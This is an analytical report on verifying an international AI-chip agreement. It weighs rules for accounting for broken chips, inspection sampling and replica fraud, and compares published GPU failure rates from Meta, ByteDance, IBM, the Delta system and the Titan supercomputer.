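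The agency's reply is more convincing about the rules than about how it applies them. In *IAEA Safeguards System*, a paper from a dialogue between Russian and US experts, Bytchkov and Cooley note that the plans are internal documents that even the state concerned can't see. They also find it unclear how the agency assesses the factors and uses them for an individual state. A government that suspects unequal treatment therefore has no way to check. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) also reports doubt about whether the agency could collect, manage and vet all the data the approach requires.

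The agency has continued with the approach, and by the end of 2019 it had plans for 132 states, according to Bytchkov and Cooley. The European Union supports the approach as more efficient and effective, according to a statement published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS. Russia still does not accept it. Kondratenkov, a Russian representative at the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, said the plans are "merely an experiment" until the agency submits a comprehensive report for the board's decision.

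An adjusted baseline for chips would probably cause a similar dispute, but with complaints from both sides. The IAEA's approach changes how much inspection a state receives, so the states with weaker systems complained. An adjusted baseline would change how many failures an inspector excuses. States with poor grids and old chips would get a larger allowance, and their better-equipped rivals would object that this made it easier for those states to cheat.

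A treaty could avoid some of this by publishing the formula and letting every state check its own figures. It could also restrict the formula to physical conditions and leave out operator skill, the factor closest to the one that caused most offense at the IAEA. But if skill causes much of the difference between operators, the inspector would again have to either set wide limits that help cheats or accuse honest but less skilled operators.

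## The case for counting a broken chip as working until it is inspected

If inspectors could find every broken chip, they would not have to estimate how many should have broken. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put this idea into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025). They want governments to halt AI development before it produces superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Under Article V of their draft, broken, defective, surplus and decommissioned chips "continue to be treated as functional chips" until inspectors help certify their destruction.

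### How the rule works

The draft covers any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state must move these chips into declared facilities and give the inspectorate a register of their locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It must update the register at least every 90 days. The state must give at least 14 days' notice and wait for approval before moving a chip, even within its own borders, and inspectors may watch the move. In an emergency, the state may move chips without this notice and approval, and inspectors verify the move afterwards.

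A broken chip stays on the register. The operator can't salvage or sell its parts without permission, and can destroy it only under inspectors' oversight, by a method they have approved. A certificate records the destruction. An annex would have to supply the details.

The accounting then needs no failure rate:

chips registered − chips certified as destroyed = chips an inspector should be able to find

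If a state registered 10,000 chips and has certificates for 300, inspectors should be able to find the other 9,700, whether 200 or 900 of them are broken. So an operator with old chips and an unreliable grid attracts no more suspicion than one with new chips. A cheat gains nothing by reporting a removed chip as failed, because the inspector will still ask to see it.

An earlier proposal was weaker on this point. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommended a US register of exported chips, random inspections of those chips, and a rule that owners report any chip they resold, destroyed or lost. Unless someone checks those reports, a smuggler could get a chip off the list inspectors choose from by reporting it destroyed.

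Scher and colleagues don't think today's chips are secure enough for remote monitoring of states. Article VII of their draft therefore provides for continuous on-site verification, which may include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use. Finding a broken chip takes little extra work when inspectors are already in the building, but more under an agreement that relies on attestation and sends inspectors only occasionally.

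Even the draft requires some estimate of failures. Article VI allows its Executive Council, initially the United States and China, to limit annual chip production while leaving room to replace aging chips. To set that limit, the Council has to estimate how many chips will need replacing. Issuing one new chip for each destruction certificate would remove the need for this estimate.

### How many chips there would be to check

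The cost estimates in CNAS suggest that inspecting every dead chip would be manageable. At failure rates of 2% to 9% a year, a million chips would yield 20,000 to 90,000 dead ones, or roughly 55 to 250 a day. CNAS assumes that owners mail chips to regional offices, where each check takes under 10 minutes of staff time and costs about $200. One officer can handle 1,000 checks a year and costs $300,000. On those figures, the inspections would take 20 to 90 officers and cost $10 million to $45 million a year in total. A million chips at the 2023 price of $40,000 each would cost $40 billion, so the inspections would add about 0.1% a year at most.

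The real workload could be much larger or much smaller. CNAS sized its program for as many as 70 million controlled chips worldwide, and at the same failure rates, 1.4 million to 6.3 million of them would fail each year. Its 10-minute estimate was also for chips that mostly work.

On the other hand, 2% to 9% may well be too high for permanent failures. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a physical replacement rate of about 0.45% a year among 1,056 A100 and H100 chips at a US supercomputing center, which would mean only about 4,500 dead chips a year per million. The rate comes from *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), which analyzed two and a half years of records from the center's Delta system. Because it reflects only about five replacements a year at a single site, it is weak evidence about other operators' chips.

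### Sampling, sealed storage and return to the maker

Inspectors may not need to see every dead chip. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed checking a random sample of a state's chips for signs of prohibited training, and similar arithmetic works for missing chips. If N chips are missing from a stock of S, the chance that *n* random checks all miss them is about (1 − N/S)ⁿ. For a probability p of picking at least one missing chip, the inspector therefore needs

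number of checks = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − N/S)

CNAS calculates that 229 checks would give a 90% chance of detecting the loss of 10,000 chips from a million. With attestation an inspector can do much better, because the chips still reporting are already accounted for, and only the silent ones need sampling. Suppose a state with a million chips reports 60,000 of them dead:

| Chips missing from the 60,000 | Checks for a 90% chance of picking one | Days for that many H100s to reach the draft's training limit |
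|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | about 140 | 12 |
| 100 | about 1,400 | 117 |

The last column uses figures from Scher and colleagues, whose draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The sample inspectors need depends on such limits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that random audits would probably catch diversion, since a frontier training run needs many chips. That seems right if the agreement restricts only the largest runs. Under the draft's much lower limit, a hundred missing chips would matter within four months, so inspectors would have to check a substantial number of chips.

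Sampling also only works if the operator lists its dead chips by identifier before the inspector chooses any, and has no time to bring a diverted one back. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends short-notice visits at random times. For export controls, Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving owners 24 to 48 hours to ship a named chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. The short deadline helps confirm that the chip was already in the country.

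Sealed storage would reduce inspectors' travel. The operator would keep dead chips in a locked store under a camera, and inspectors would check a batch at a time and seal it. The IAEA already has more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. A seal only shows that nobody has opened the container since the inspector closed it, so if inspectors came every three months on a known schedule, an operator could report a chip dead just after one visit, use it elsewhere, and put it in the store just before the next.

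Another option is to send the dead chip to its maker, which should be best at recognizing its own product and could replace it. The draft's 14 days' notice would add to the repair time, but with 6% of chips failing each year, two extra weeks of waiting would idle about 0.2% of the fleet, or nearly 2% if the operator had to send the whole eight-chip node. Trust is a bigger problem, because China is unlikely to let an American company decide whether Chinese operators are honest. Inspectors from both sides would probably have to be present when the maker examined the chip.

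### Whether the dead chip is the right chip

A dead chip's identity is harder to prove than a working chip's. Serial numbers can be forged or moved, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest using them for screening, then switching the chip on and confirming its identity by attestation, which is impossible if the chip is completely dead.

US prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Supermicro conspired to divert AI servers to China, in a scheme that used thousands of non-working replicas to make it look as if the originals were still in a Southeast Asian warehouse (Fortune, 2026). According to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the indictment alleges that two people used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto replicas before a US Commerce Department check in December 2025.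 Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should test whether equipment works, but this test would not expose a replica of a chip reported as broken, because the inspector would expect that chip not to work.

The draft's rule has a serious weakness because a state could remove 500 working chips, report them broken, and have inspectors supervise the destruction of 500 replicas. The state would then hold certificates clearing it of responsibility for chips that were running somewhere else, so examining the presented chips before they are destroyed matters more than destroying them.

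Many faulty chips can probably still sign a message. One with bad memory or a broken link to its neighbors may start up well enough on a test bench, and inspectors could clear it quickly. They could then spend their time on chips that don't respond, perhaps using X-rays or opening some of them. This should expose a crude replica, but a cheat might substitute a genuine dead chip bought as scrap. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy up broken chips and that monitors watch the repair trade, to stop people from repairing chips for secret use. The same measures would make it harder for a cheat to get dead chips to use as substitutes.

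Repairs complicate identification further because they can separate the label on the outside of the equipment from the attestation key inside the chip. If a technician moves a working chip to a new board, the key stays the same but the label may change. If the maker sends a replacement, both change, and the old chip still has to be accounted for. A cheat could also fit a dead chip to a registered board and keep the working chip. The register should therefore record both identifiers, and an inspector should see the old and new parts together before anyone changes the entry.

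The draft's ban on salvage would prevent much of this, but it would also stop an honest operator from using one dead board to repair another. Article V has no procedure for repairs and lets a broken chip leave the register only if it is destroyed. These rules would be hardest on operators who depend on unofficial repair shops.

### Chips that are working again when the inspector arrives

At the Lablup cluster's rate, a million chips would have about 130,000 faults a year that a restart, reset or reboot might clear. If those remedies worked, an inspector would nearly always find the chip in place and running. The inspector could confirm where the chip was that day, but would learn very little about how it had been used during the attestation gap.

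An operator could also misuse the chip without moving it out of the building, by blocking its messages, using it for prohibited training, and then reconnecting it and reporting a crash. If an inspector excused silence for 1% of total chip time in a fleet of 100,000 chips, the operator would have the equivalent of 1,000 unmonitored chips all year, or 10,000 for about 36 days.

Counting every broken chip as working doesn't help when the dispute is over lost time, because the operator has no broken chip to produce. The inspector still needs a baseline for how much time an honest operator loses, which depends partly on how quickly it recovers from temporary faults. Power measurements and cameras would narrow the uncertainty. If a node was supposedly down for a day but drew full power throughout, a crash would be a poor explanation.

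### Using a baseline to decide where to look

A baseline for permanent failures is still useful for choosing which sites to visit. If an operator has 50,000 chips and the baseline is 4% a year, the inspector expects about 167 failures a month, with a standard deviation of 13 if failures are independent. Suppose the operator reports 220 one month, and the inspector asks to see 50 of the failed chips, chosen at random. If all 50 are there and are the right chips, the inspector can be 90% confident that no more than about 10 of the 220 are missing. The high count is then probably due to a bad month or a wrong baseline.

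If several of the 50 are missing, the missing chips are the evidence, and the inspector no longer needs the count of 220. They don't prove a violation, because a technician may have put a chip in the wrong box or sent it for repair without giving notice. CNAS treats a missing chip as grounds for further investigation, as do Avellar and Grunewald.

When the baseline only triggers inspections, an error in it leads to a visit to an honest operator instead of an accusation. Inspectors would still visit operators with poor power or old chips more often than others, but adjusting the trigger to those operators' conditions would reduce this burden.

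An operator who cheated but stayed below the limit would never set off the trigger, so inspectors should also check a few chips reported as failed everywhere. If a tenth of an operator's reported failures each month were really removals, ten random checks a month would have a 65% chance of finding at least one in the first month and an over 99% chance within six months.

Nvidia is starting to combine remote and physical checks to stop its chips from reaching restricted countries. It is requiring cloud companies outside the United States to run its verification software and will send inspectors to their sites, according to *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026).

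If the first visit leaves doubts, inspectors need something between dropping the matter and declaring a violation. Baker and colleagues, in their 2025 working paper for the research organization RAND, describe five increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings:

1. **Clarification.** The inspector asks the state to explain, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts. For chips, the answer might be repair logs or records of a power cut.
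2. **Focused investigation.** Inspectors apply their usual methods more intensively to one site or organization, for example by sampling more of its chips. The cost also encourages operators to keep good records. The IAEA's equivalent is to redo a facility's whole inventory.
3. **More intrusive verification.** Inspectors get more detailed test results than the agreement normally allows, and in the end might read the operator's code, at the expense of confidentiality.
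4. **Precautionary pauses.** In extreme cases the state switches off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation, which could be very expensive.
5. **Partial penalties.** The other parties impose part of a penalty, or impose one with some probability, so that a state can't profit from a series of ambiguous violations.

High failure counts alone are a poor reason for partial penalties, because an honest state with a failing power grid could have the same series of suspicious months as a cheating state. The case for penalizing a state is much stronger when it repeatedly cannot present the chips it has reported as broken.

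Under the draft agreement, a state must acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If the Executive Council approves a challenge inspection (a visit to a suspected site), the state must grant access within 24 hours. But each state can receive at most 20 such inspections a year, and each one needs the Council's consensus, so the United States and China could each block a challenge inspection on its own territory. For those two states in particular, checks on broken chips would have to be part of the routine verification at declared sites, which doesn't need a new vote each time.

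## How much failure rates differ between operators using the same chips

Even an inspector who uses a baseline only to decide which sites to visit needs to know how much failure rates differ between honest operators. If the rates were nearly the same, using one baseline for every operator would do little harm. Published rates differ enormously, mostly because operators count different things as failures. The one good comparison that uses the same definition of failure for every operator shows a difference of about three to one.

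### Two A100 clusters at one company

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 11 months of records from two Meta research clusters, one with about 16,000 GPUs and the other with about 8,000. Both clusters have the same overall design and use Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100, in the same type of eight-chip server. The larger cluster had 6.50 failures per thousand node-days and the smaller one had 2.34.

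The researchers looked at jobs running on more than 128 GPUs. They counted a failure when a node stopped responding, or when a job crashed at about the same time as a critical health check failed. If each failure had broken one chip, the annual chip failure rates would be 30% and 11%. But faulty network links and lost connections to file storage were among the main causes, and neither means that a chip is broken.

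Chance can't explain the difference between the two rates, which probably rest on something like 2,000 and 300 failures, judging by the GPU-hours in the study. Meta also replaced GPUs in the larger cluster at about three times the rate in the smaller one, which suggests that the hardware there failed more often. Kokolis and colleagues report the replacement rates only as a ratio, so readers can't tell how many chips either cluster lost.

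They suggest that heavier workloads may have put more strain on the GPUs in the larger cluster, which trained large language models among other things. The smaller cluster focused on vision research and ran more jobs on a single GPU. This is plausible, but the clusters may also have differed in cooling, power supply or the batch their chips came from. Hours of use probably don't explain the difference, because average utilization was 83% in the larger cluster and 85% in the smaller one.

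A baseline adjusted for chip model, server design and hours of use would give the two clusters the same expected failure rate, even though one failed nearly three times as often. Adjusting for operator skill wouldn't separate them either, since the same company ran both. Adjusting for workload might work better, but the inspector would have to know what each state is computing, and states will want to keep that secret. Average power draw might be a usable substitute.

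The larger cluster's failure rate also varied over time, with a 30-day average ranging from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per thousand node-days. If all of its roughly 2,000 nodes were in use, that would be between 150 and 1,050 failures a month. An inspector who expected the long-run average of 390, with a standard deviation of 20 from chance alone, would find the worst month more than 30 standard deviations above that average. One honest operator's failure rate can therefore vary more from month to month than the average rates of these two clusters differed.

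### How operations change the real and recorded rates

Some of those swings were real changes in reliability. In late 2023 the main cause of failed jobs in the larger cluster was a bug in the GPU driver, the software through which the server controls the chip, and a patch fixed it. An operator with identical chips who got the patch six months later would have had those failures for six more months. In early summer 2024, network links on a few nodes failed repeatedly and temporarily raised the rate in both clusters.

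Another increase came at least partly from better detection. Meta's software runs health checks on each node every five minutes, and in spring 2024 engineers added one for missing connections to file storage. Missing connections soon became a major recorded cause of failure. Kokolis and colleagues explain that a new check tends to raise the recorded rate because it reveals faults that probably existed before.

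A better-run operator may report more failures than a careless one. For example, some chips develop silent data corruption, which means they return wrong results without reporting an error. According to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, Nvidia's diagnostic tool catches only about 70% of these cases in production. An operator who relies on that tool alone will leave some faulty chips in service, where they continue to attest, so the inspector will have no reason to ask about them. ByteDance wrote extra tests to find such chips, and it has more chips to report as those tests improve.

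Operators also differ in how quickly they remove a suspect node from service. At Meta, Kokolis and colleagues built a system to find "lemon nodes", servers that fail repeatedly but pass ordinary health checks. It identified 40 across the two clusters, less than 2% of the nodes in each. Removing them cut the share of large jobs that failed from 14% to 4%. If the engineers took all 40 offline at once, 320 chips would stop attesting, although a GPU was the root cause in only about 28% of cases. Faulty server memory was the cause in another 21%. The operator's record would look worse in the month of the cleanup and better afterwards.

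During large training jobs, when ByteDance's engineers can't quickly tell which machine is faulty, their software removes a whole group of machines that work on the same part of the model. In a job on 9,600 GPUs, this means removing eight machines, or 64 chips, even though usually only one or two of the machines are faulty. ByteDance does this because thousands of other GPUs would otherwise sit idle during the search. An inspector who counted every machine removed this way as broken would usually overstate the number of faulty machines at least fourfold.

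ByteDance is also trying to remove chips before they fail. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that monitors temperature, power, memory errors and other signals in a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs. In tests on past data, its correct warnings came a median of 17 to 36 hours before a repair ticket, depending on the type of fault. ByteDance has deployed a version that predicts one kind of memory failure, and 80% of its warnings proved correct within two days. If an operator removes a chip as soon as the software flags it, an inspector who tests the chip may find that it still works. This could be good maintenance, though it would look suspicious to an inspector who expected a dead chip.

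One fault type in that study is a count of uncorrected memory errors "over ByteDance limit". ByteDance chose this limit, so an operator with a higher one could keep an identical chip in service and record no failure. Only 41% of the maintenance tickets concerned hardware, while 46% concerned software and 13% the facility or its environment. Sun and colleagues give no failure rate per chip.

Labels can vary just as much within one company. An earlier ByteDance classification, which Lablup reproduces, attributes 38.9% of failures to GPU memory errors. In the company's 2025 table of training incidents, the equivalent category makes up 0.3%, while a broad category of errors from Nvidia's programming software makes up 36.1%. The newer table includes many incidents unrelated to hardware, which would lower the memory share, but not a hundredfold. Many memory faults were probably counted in the broad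 category. Such faults are hard to classify because the same symptom can have different causes. Of 62 illegal memory accesses in ByteDance's large jobs over one month, engineers traced 21 to infrastructure and 41 to users' code.

### Errors and replacements on the Delta system

Records from a single site can show how much error counts differ from counts of dead chips. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) studied Delta, the University of Illinois system whose records are also the source of the 0.45% replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite. Delta has 448 A100s and 608 H100s. The study covers 11.7 million GPU-hours, from 895 days of A100 use and 146 days of H100 use.

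The A100s had 14,821 critical errors, or about 13 per chip per year, and Delta's staff replaced four chips. The H100s had 1,821 critical errors, and staff replaced two chips. Over half of the A100 errors and nearly all of the H100 errors came from the unit that manages access to memory. Faulty user code can also trigger errors in this unit.

The replacements work out to 0.36% a year for the A100s and 0.82% for the H100s. With only six replacements in all, chance could easily account for the difference. Both rates may also be lower than they would be for AI training, because average GPU utilization was 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s, about three-quarters of jobs used a single GPU, and much of the work was ordinary scientific computing.

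H100 memory had 3.2 times as many errors per GPU that the chip's built-in correction could not fix as A100 memory did, or about 9.9% a year against 3.1%. Most of the difference comes from capacity, since each H100 has 96 gigabytes of memory and each A100 has 40. Per gigabyte, the H100 rate was about a third higher. There were only 34 of these errors on the A100s and 24 on the H100s, so chance could explain the per-gigabyte difference, though probably not the whole factor of 3.2. Most of these errors do not permanently disable the chip, because it can replace a damaged row of memory with a spare or shut down only the affected program. One or the other worked for 92% of the errors on the H100s.

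Other hardware errors were much rarer on the H100s than on the A100s. A small control processor that takes over some of the driver's work failed to respond 3,857 times on the A100s but only three times on the H100s. The links between GPUs produced 1,922 errors on the A100s and none on the H100s. Cui and colleagues credit driver updates and the tighter packaging of Delta's H100s, which come in modules that combine the GPU with an ordinary processor. The result may not hold for H100s in the more common eight-chip servers. An adjusted baseline might therefore need separate rates for different servers and driver versions, even for the same chip.

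Cui and colleagues estimate node availability at 99.4% for the A100s and 99.3% for the H100s, or nine to ten minutes of downtime a day. They calculated these figures from error rates and average recovery times of 0.88 and 2.2 hours, on the cautious assumption that every critical error interrupts a node. They also count 5,700 node-hours lost to GPU downtime. If that covers both sets of nodes, it is about 0.2% of the total, so actual availability was probably higher than they estimated. Even on the lower estimate, the nodes would easily meet a 98% requirement like the one for the test ban treaty's stations.

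A few recoveries took far longer than average. After one memory error on an H100, the node accepted no new jobs for 19 hours. In another incident, a reboot put an H100 node back in service after two minutes. Much of the difference may come from how staff handle running jobs. Before a reboot they usually "drain" the node, letting its other jobs finish without starting new ones. The healthy chips could keep attesting during the drain, so 19 hours of lost scheduling time might produce an attestation gap of only a few minutes. An operator who rebooted at once would record a shorter recovery but interrupt its users' jobs.

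### Newer chips

Failure rates probably differ most between operators when a chip is new and nobody yet knows how it fails. *SIGMA* (2025), a Microsoft Research paper, describes a cluster of AI accelerators early in their life, without naming the model. At first, a system of more than 1,600 chips averaged 5.52 disruptions a day. If each node held eight chips, that is up to 28 disruptions per thousand node-days, over four times the failure rate in Meta's larger A100 cluster. Some disruptions had no defined error code, so engineers had to diagnose them by hand.

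The team began testing nodes before giving them jobs and automated much of the repair process. The time to return a faulty node to service fell from 116 hours to 12. Repair time matters to an inspector because the number of chips missing at any moment is roughly the failure rate multiplied by the repair time. If every disruption took out one eight-chip node, 5.52 disruptions a day would leave about 13% of the cluster missing with the longer repair time and 1.4% with the shorter one. The improvement took only a few months, with the same chips and the same operator.

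Meta had a similar experience when it added AMD's MI350X chips to a fleet that had used only Nvidia GPUs. According to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), the rate of training failures more than halved from its peak as engineers dealt with memory faults, silent data corruption and other problems that appeared only at large scale, and it is now approaching the Nvidia fleet's rate. A state that received the same chips a year later could benefit if AMD or Meta shared the fixes. Otherwise, its engineers would have to find many of the faults themselves.

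There is less evidence about how Nvidia's newer chips compare with its older ones. Lablup's 504 B200s had 4.9 recorded failures per thousand node-days, which is between the rates of Meta's two A100 clusters. Because there were only 17 events, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 8. Some of the events were also cases of slow performance. These data are too limited to show whether the B200 is more or less reliable than the A100.

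Meta's figures for larger jobs also leave the question open. Salpekar and colleagues report that training on 100,000 GPUs fails about every 18 minutes, or 6.4 times per thousand node-days with eight GPUs per node. Their job on about 32,000 GPUs failed 2.3 times per thousand node-days. At that rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail about every 50 minutes. The larger system spans several buildings, so its network may be less reliable, or the two figures may count different events. Salpekar and colleagues call the 18-minute figure an estimate in one place and production data in another.

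### Figures that only look comparable

*The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (Gershon, Seelam and colleagues, 2024) reports that hardware failures crashed about 2% of the company's A100 servers per month on average over two years, and as many as 5% in the worst case. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Huawei, cites this as 2% to 5% of nodes failing each month, which makes an average and a maximum look like a normal range. An inspector who took the middle of that range, 3.5%, would expect about 75% more failures than IBM had on average.

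The figure also counts servers, not chips, and 2% a month is 24% of servers a year. If each crash came from one failed chip, the annual failure rate would be 3% per chip, but if each crash stopped all eight chips in the server from attesting, the attestation gaps would equal 24% of the chips. The most common cause was a fault in the board that holds all eight GPUs, and in most such cases the vendor had to repair or replace the system.

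IBM's average of 0.66 crashes per thousand node-days is several times lower than Meta's failure rate, but the two aren't directly comparable because IBM's figure leaves out every fault that didn't crash the server. These faults include many GPU failures, corrupted memory and broken network ports. They also include IBM's most frequent problem, a slowdown in the link between the GPU and the rest of the server, which a reset fixes at least 95% of the time. In another case, a power fault made one node run about three times slower than the rest and held up a job on 768 GPUs, though the node's chips could still have attested normally.

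The table converts the published figures to one unit, assuming eight chips per node.

| Source and chips | Events per thousand node-days | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Kokolis and colleagues, larger A100 cluster | 6.5 | Failures of large jobs linked to a node or a critical alarm |
| Kokolis and colleagues, smaller A100 cluster | 2.3 | The same |
| Salpekar and colleagues, about 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 | All unexpected interruptions to one recurring job |
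| Salpekar and colleagues, 100,000 GPUs | 6.4 | Failures that stop the job |
| Lablup, 504 B200s | 4.9 | Recorded failures, including slow performance |
| *SIGMA*, over 1,600 new accelerators | Up to 28 | System disruptions soon after deployment |
| Gershon and colleagues, A100s | 0.66 | Server crashes caused by hardware |
| Cui and colleagues, 448 A100s | About 300 | Critical GPU errors |
| Cui and colleagues, the same A100s | 0.08 | GPU replacements |

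Only the first two rows share a chip, a definition and an operator. The match between the smaller A100 cluster and the 32,000-GPU job is partly a coincidence, because hardware caused only 78% of the job's interruptions and its figure also counts the rest, including software bugs and host maintenance. The last two rows describe the same chips over the same period, yet their figures differ by a factor of 3,700. The definition of a failure can therefore matter far more than who runs the chips, and if a treaty set a failure baseline without one, each operator could choose its own.

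For detecting concealed removal, the most useful figure is the number of chips that leave service for good. Suppose the best operators replace 0.45% of their chips a year, as Delta did, and others replace three times as many, as in Meta's larger cluster. An operator with 10,000 chips would then replace 45 a year at the lower rate and 135 at the higher one. A uniform baseline set at the higher rate would let the better operator hide the removal of about 90 chips a year, or 0.9% of its fleet. For a state with a million chips, that percentage is 9,000 chips, which could reach the training limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in under two days. A threefold difference is therefore fairly harmless for a small fleet but not for a very large one. This calculation combines rates from two unrelated sites, so it gives only a rough idea of the scale.

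### Who publishes failure data

Almost all of these figures come from operators with plenty of money and expert help. Meta, Microsoft, IBM and ByteDance employ large engineering teams. IBM could also send broken systems back to the vendor, and it kept about 10% of its nodes as spares. Delta belongs to a national supercomputing center. Lablup's cluster is much smaller, but five organizations shared its monitoring data, including Nvidia's Korean office.

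None of these studies covers an operator with second-hand chips, no support from the maker and an unreliable power supply. Such an operator's failure rate is probably higher, so the real difference between states could well be more than threefold. The recorded difference might be smaller, though, because an operator with poor monitoring would miss some of its faults.

The published rates may also be atypical of the operators that supplied them. Several of the papers present a new system for handling failures, so their authors have a reason to emphasize how bad failures were before it. *SIGMA*, for example, reports the disruption rate from the first weeks of deployment. But none of these operators was being inspected, so they had no reason to report working chips as broken.

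## How age, defective batches and gray-market origin change failure rates

Delta's replacement records for A100s cover two and a half years, which is too short to show much about how chips age. One of the fullest records of GPU aging comes from Titan, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States ran from 2012 to 2019. For roughly the first two years, about one of Titan's GPUs failed each week, but then a hidden defect began causing several failures a day.

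### Early failures, steady service and wear-out

Engineers often divide the life of a fleet into three periods. The failure rate starts high and falls as faults from manufacture and installation appear. It then stays low and fairly steady until parts wear out and it rises again. Not every product follows this pattern, and a defect can make the final rise begin years earlier.

The Weibull distribution, a common formula for failure rates, makes the rate at age *t* proportional to t^(k−1). The rate falls with age if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. Min, Hong and colleagues fitted this formula to one kind of GPU failure on the Titan supercomputer (*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, 2023) and got an estimate equivalent to k = 5. At that value, the rate grows with the fourth power of age, so a GPU twice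 as old fails in this way at 16 times the rate.

When wear-out is this steep, a fleet's average age predicts its failure rate poorly. If every chip is three years old, the failure rate is proportional to 3⁴, or 81. If half the chips are one year old and half are five, the average age is still three, but the rate is proportional to (1 + 625) ÷ 2, or 313, nearly four times as high. An inspector who adjusts for age therefore needs to know how many chips are of each age.

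Researchers usually present lifetimes as a survival curve, which plots the share of chips still working against their age. Many lifetimes are censored, meaning that the chip was still working when the study ended or left it early for some other reason. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of Variational Inference for Lifetime Data with Spatial Correlations*, list examples of lifetimes from Titan. One GPU failed after 4.00 years, another had gone 5.91 years without the type of failure they were studying, and a third dropped out of the records after 0.44 years.

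The usual remedy, the Kaplan-Meier method, calculates what share of the chips still under observation survives each period, then multiplies these shares together. Suppose 2 of 100 chips fail in their first year, the operator then sells 30 working ones, and 4 of the remaining 68 fail in the second year. Estimated survival after two years is 98/100 × 64/68, or 92%. Counting six failures among the original 100 chips would give 94%, which is too high because it treats all 30 sold chips as survivors when nobody knows how they fared. The method assumes that chips that leave are no more likely to fail than those that stay.

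### What happened to Titan

Titan had 18,688 nodes, each with a single Nvidia K20X GPU on its own circuit board, or card. Its first serious problem was in the motherboards rather than these cards. To pass its acceptance tests, Titan had to complete 95% of its work over 14 days, but it managed only 92% to 93%, according to HotHardware's *Solder Problems Trip Up Titan Supercomputer, Delay Final Certification*. After several months, engineers traced the trouble to the solder on the motherboards, which came from Cray, the company that built the machine.

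Titan's GPUs did well at first. *Reliability Lessons Learned From GPU Experience With The Titan Supercomputer*, by Tiwari, Gupta and colleagues, reports about one double-bit error a week between June 2013 and February 2015, a considerably lower rate than the maker's data sheet had implied. A double-bit error is a memory error that the chip can detect but not correct, and on Titan it always crashed the program. Tiwari and colleagues partly credit stress tests that weeded out bad GPUs before the machine went into production. Staff also moved cards with double-bit errors to a separate cluster for more testing, and returned those that kept failing.

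Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues report in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that GPU failures began to rise in July 2015. Double-bit errors ended 58 jobs in all of 2015 and 47 in the first two months of 2016, but the scale of the problem became clear only in April 2016. At the peak, Titan was losing an average of 12 nodes a day. By late 2016, Oak Ridge, Cray and Nvidia had traced the failures to a manufacturing fault on the card, not in the GPU chip itself. Min and colleagues describe the fault as failing resistors. Heat and age both made a failure more likely.

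Staff could not easily repair the faulty part, so they had to replace whole K20X cards, which Nvidia had stopped making. By July 2017, Nvidia had found or manufactured enough replacements for 9,500 cards, about half of those in the machine.

The table converts the figures in Zimmer and colleagues to annual rates.

| Period or group | Reported failures | Per card per year |
|---|---|---|
| Projected before operation | One a day | 2.0% |
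| Early years | One a week | 0.28% |
| Peak | 12 nodes a day | 23% |
| Older cards after the replacements | 5 a day among 9,188 | 20% |
| Newer cards after the replacements | 1 a day among 9,500 | 3.8% |

These rows do not all count the same thing. The early figure is for failures that stopped a job, while the peak figure is for nodes lost. Staff also left a card in place until it had produced several errors, because a healthy card can produce one.

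No single failure rate would have suited Titan throughout its life. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell et al., 2020) analyzed over 100,000 years of combined GPU service. The older cards had 4,220 first failures and the newer ones only a few, for an average of roughly 4% a year over the machine's life. An inspector who expected that rate would have allowed about 750 failures a year. Only about 50 GPUs a year failed in the early years, so a cheating operator could have removed 700 more each year and reported them as failures. At the peak, 12 GPUs failed a day, when the inspector would have expected two.

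A margin for chance would not have helped either. If failures are independent, a yearly count of 750 has a standard deviation of about 27, but cards that share a defect and an installation date tend to fail together. For more than a year, even an honest operator with the maker's help could not have told the inspector why its cards were failing. During that year, the inspector's best evidence would probably have come from other operators. If a defect is real, operators with cards from the same batch should see a similar rise in failures once their cards reach the same age, after allowing for differences in heat.

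### Old cards, new cards and cards removed early

The newer cards were clearly more reliable, but the fivefold gap in the table is rough. Zimmer and colleagues use the two rates in a deliberately simplified example about job scheduling, and neither rate fits the survival data well. Five failures a day would have meant about 3,650 among the older cards over Titan's last two years, leaving too few of the 4,220 first failures to account for the peak. One a day would have meant about 730 among the newer cards, yet Min and colleagues found that no newer card had failed in most of Titan's 200 cabinets. Repeat errors on the same cards could explain some of the difference, since the survival data count only each card's first failure.

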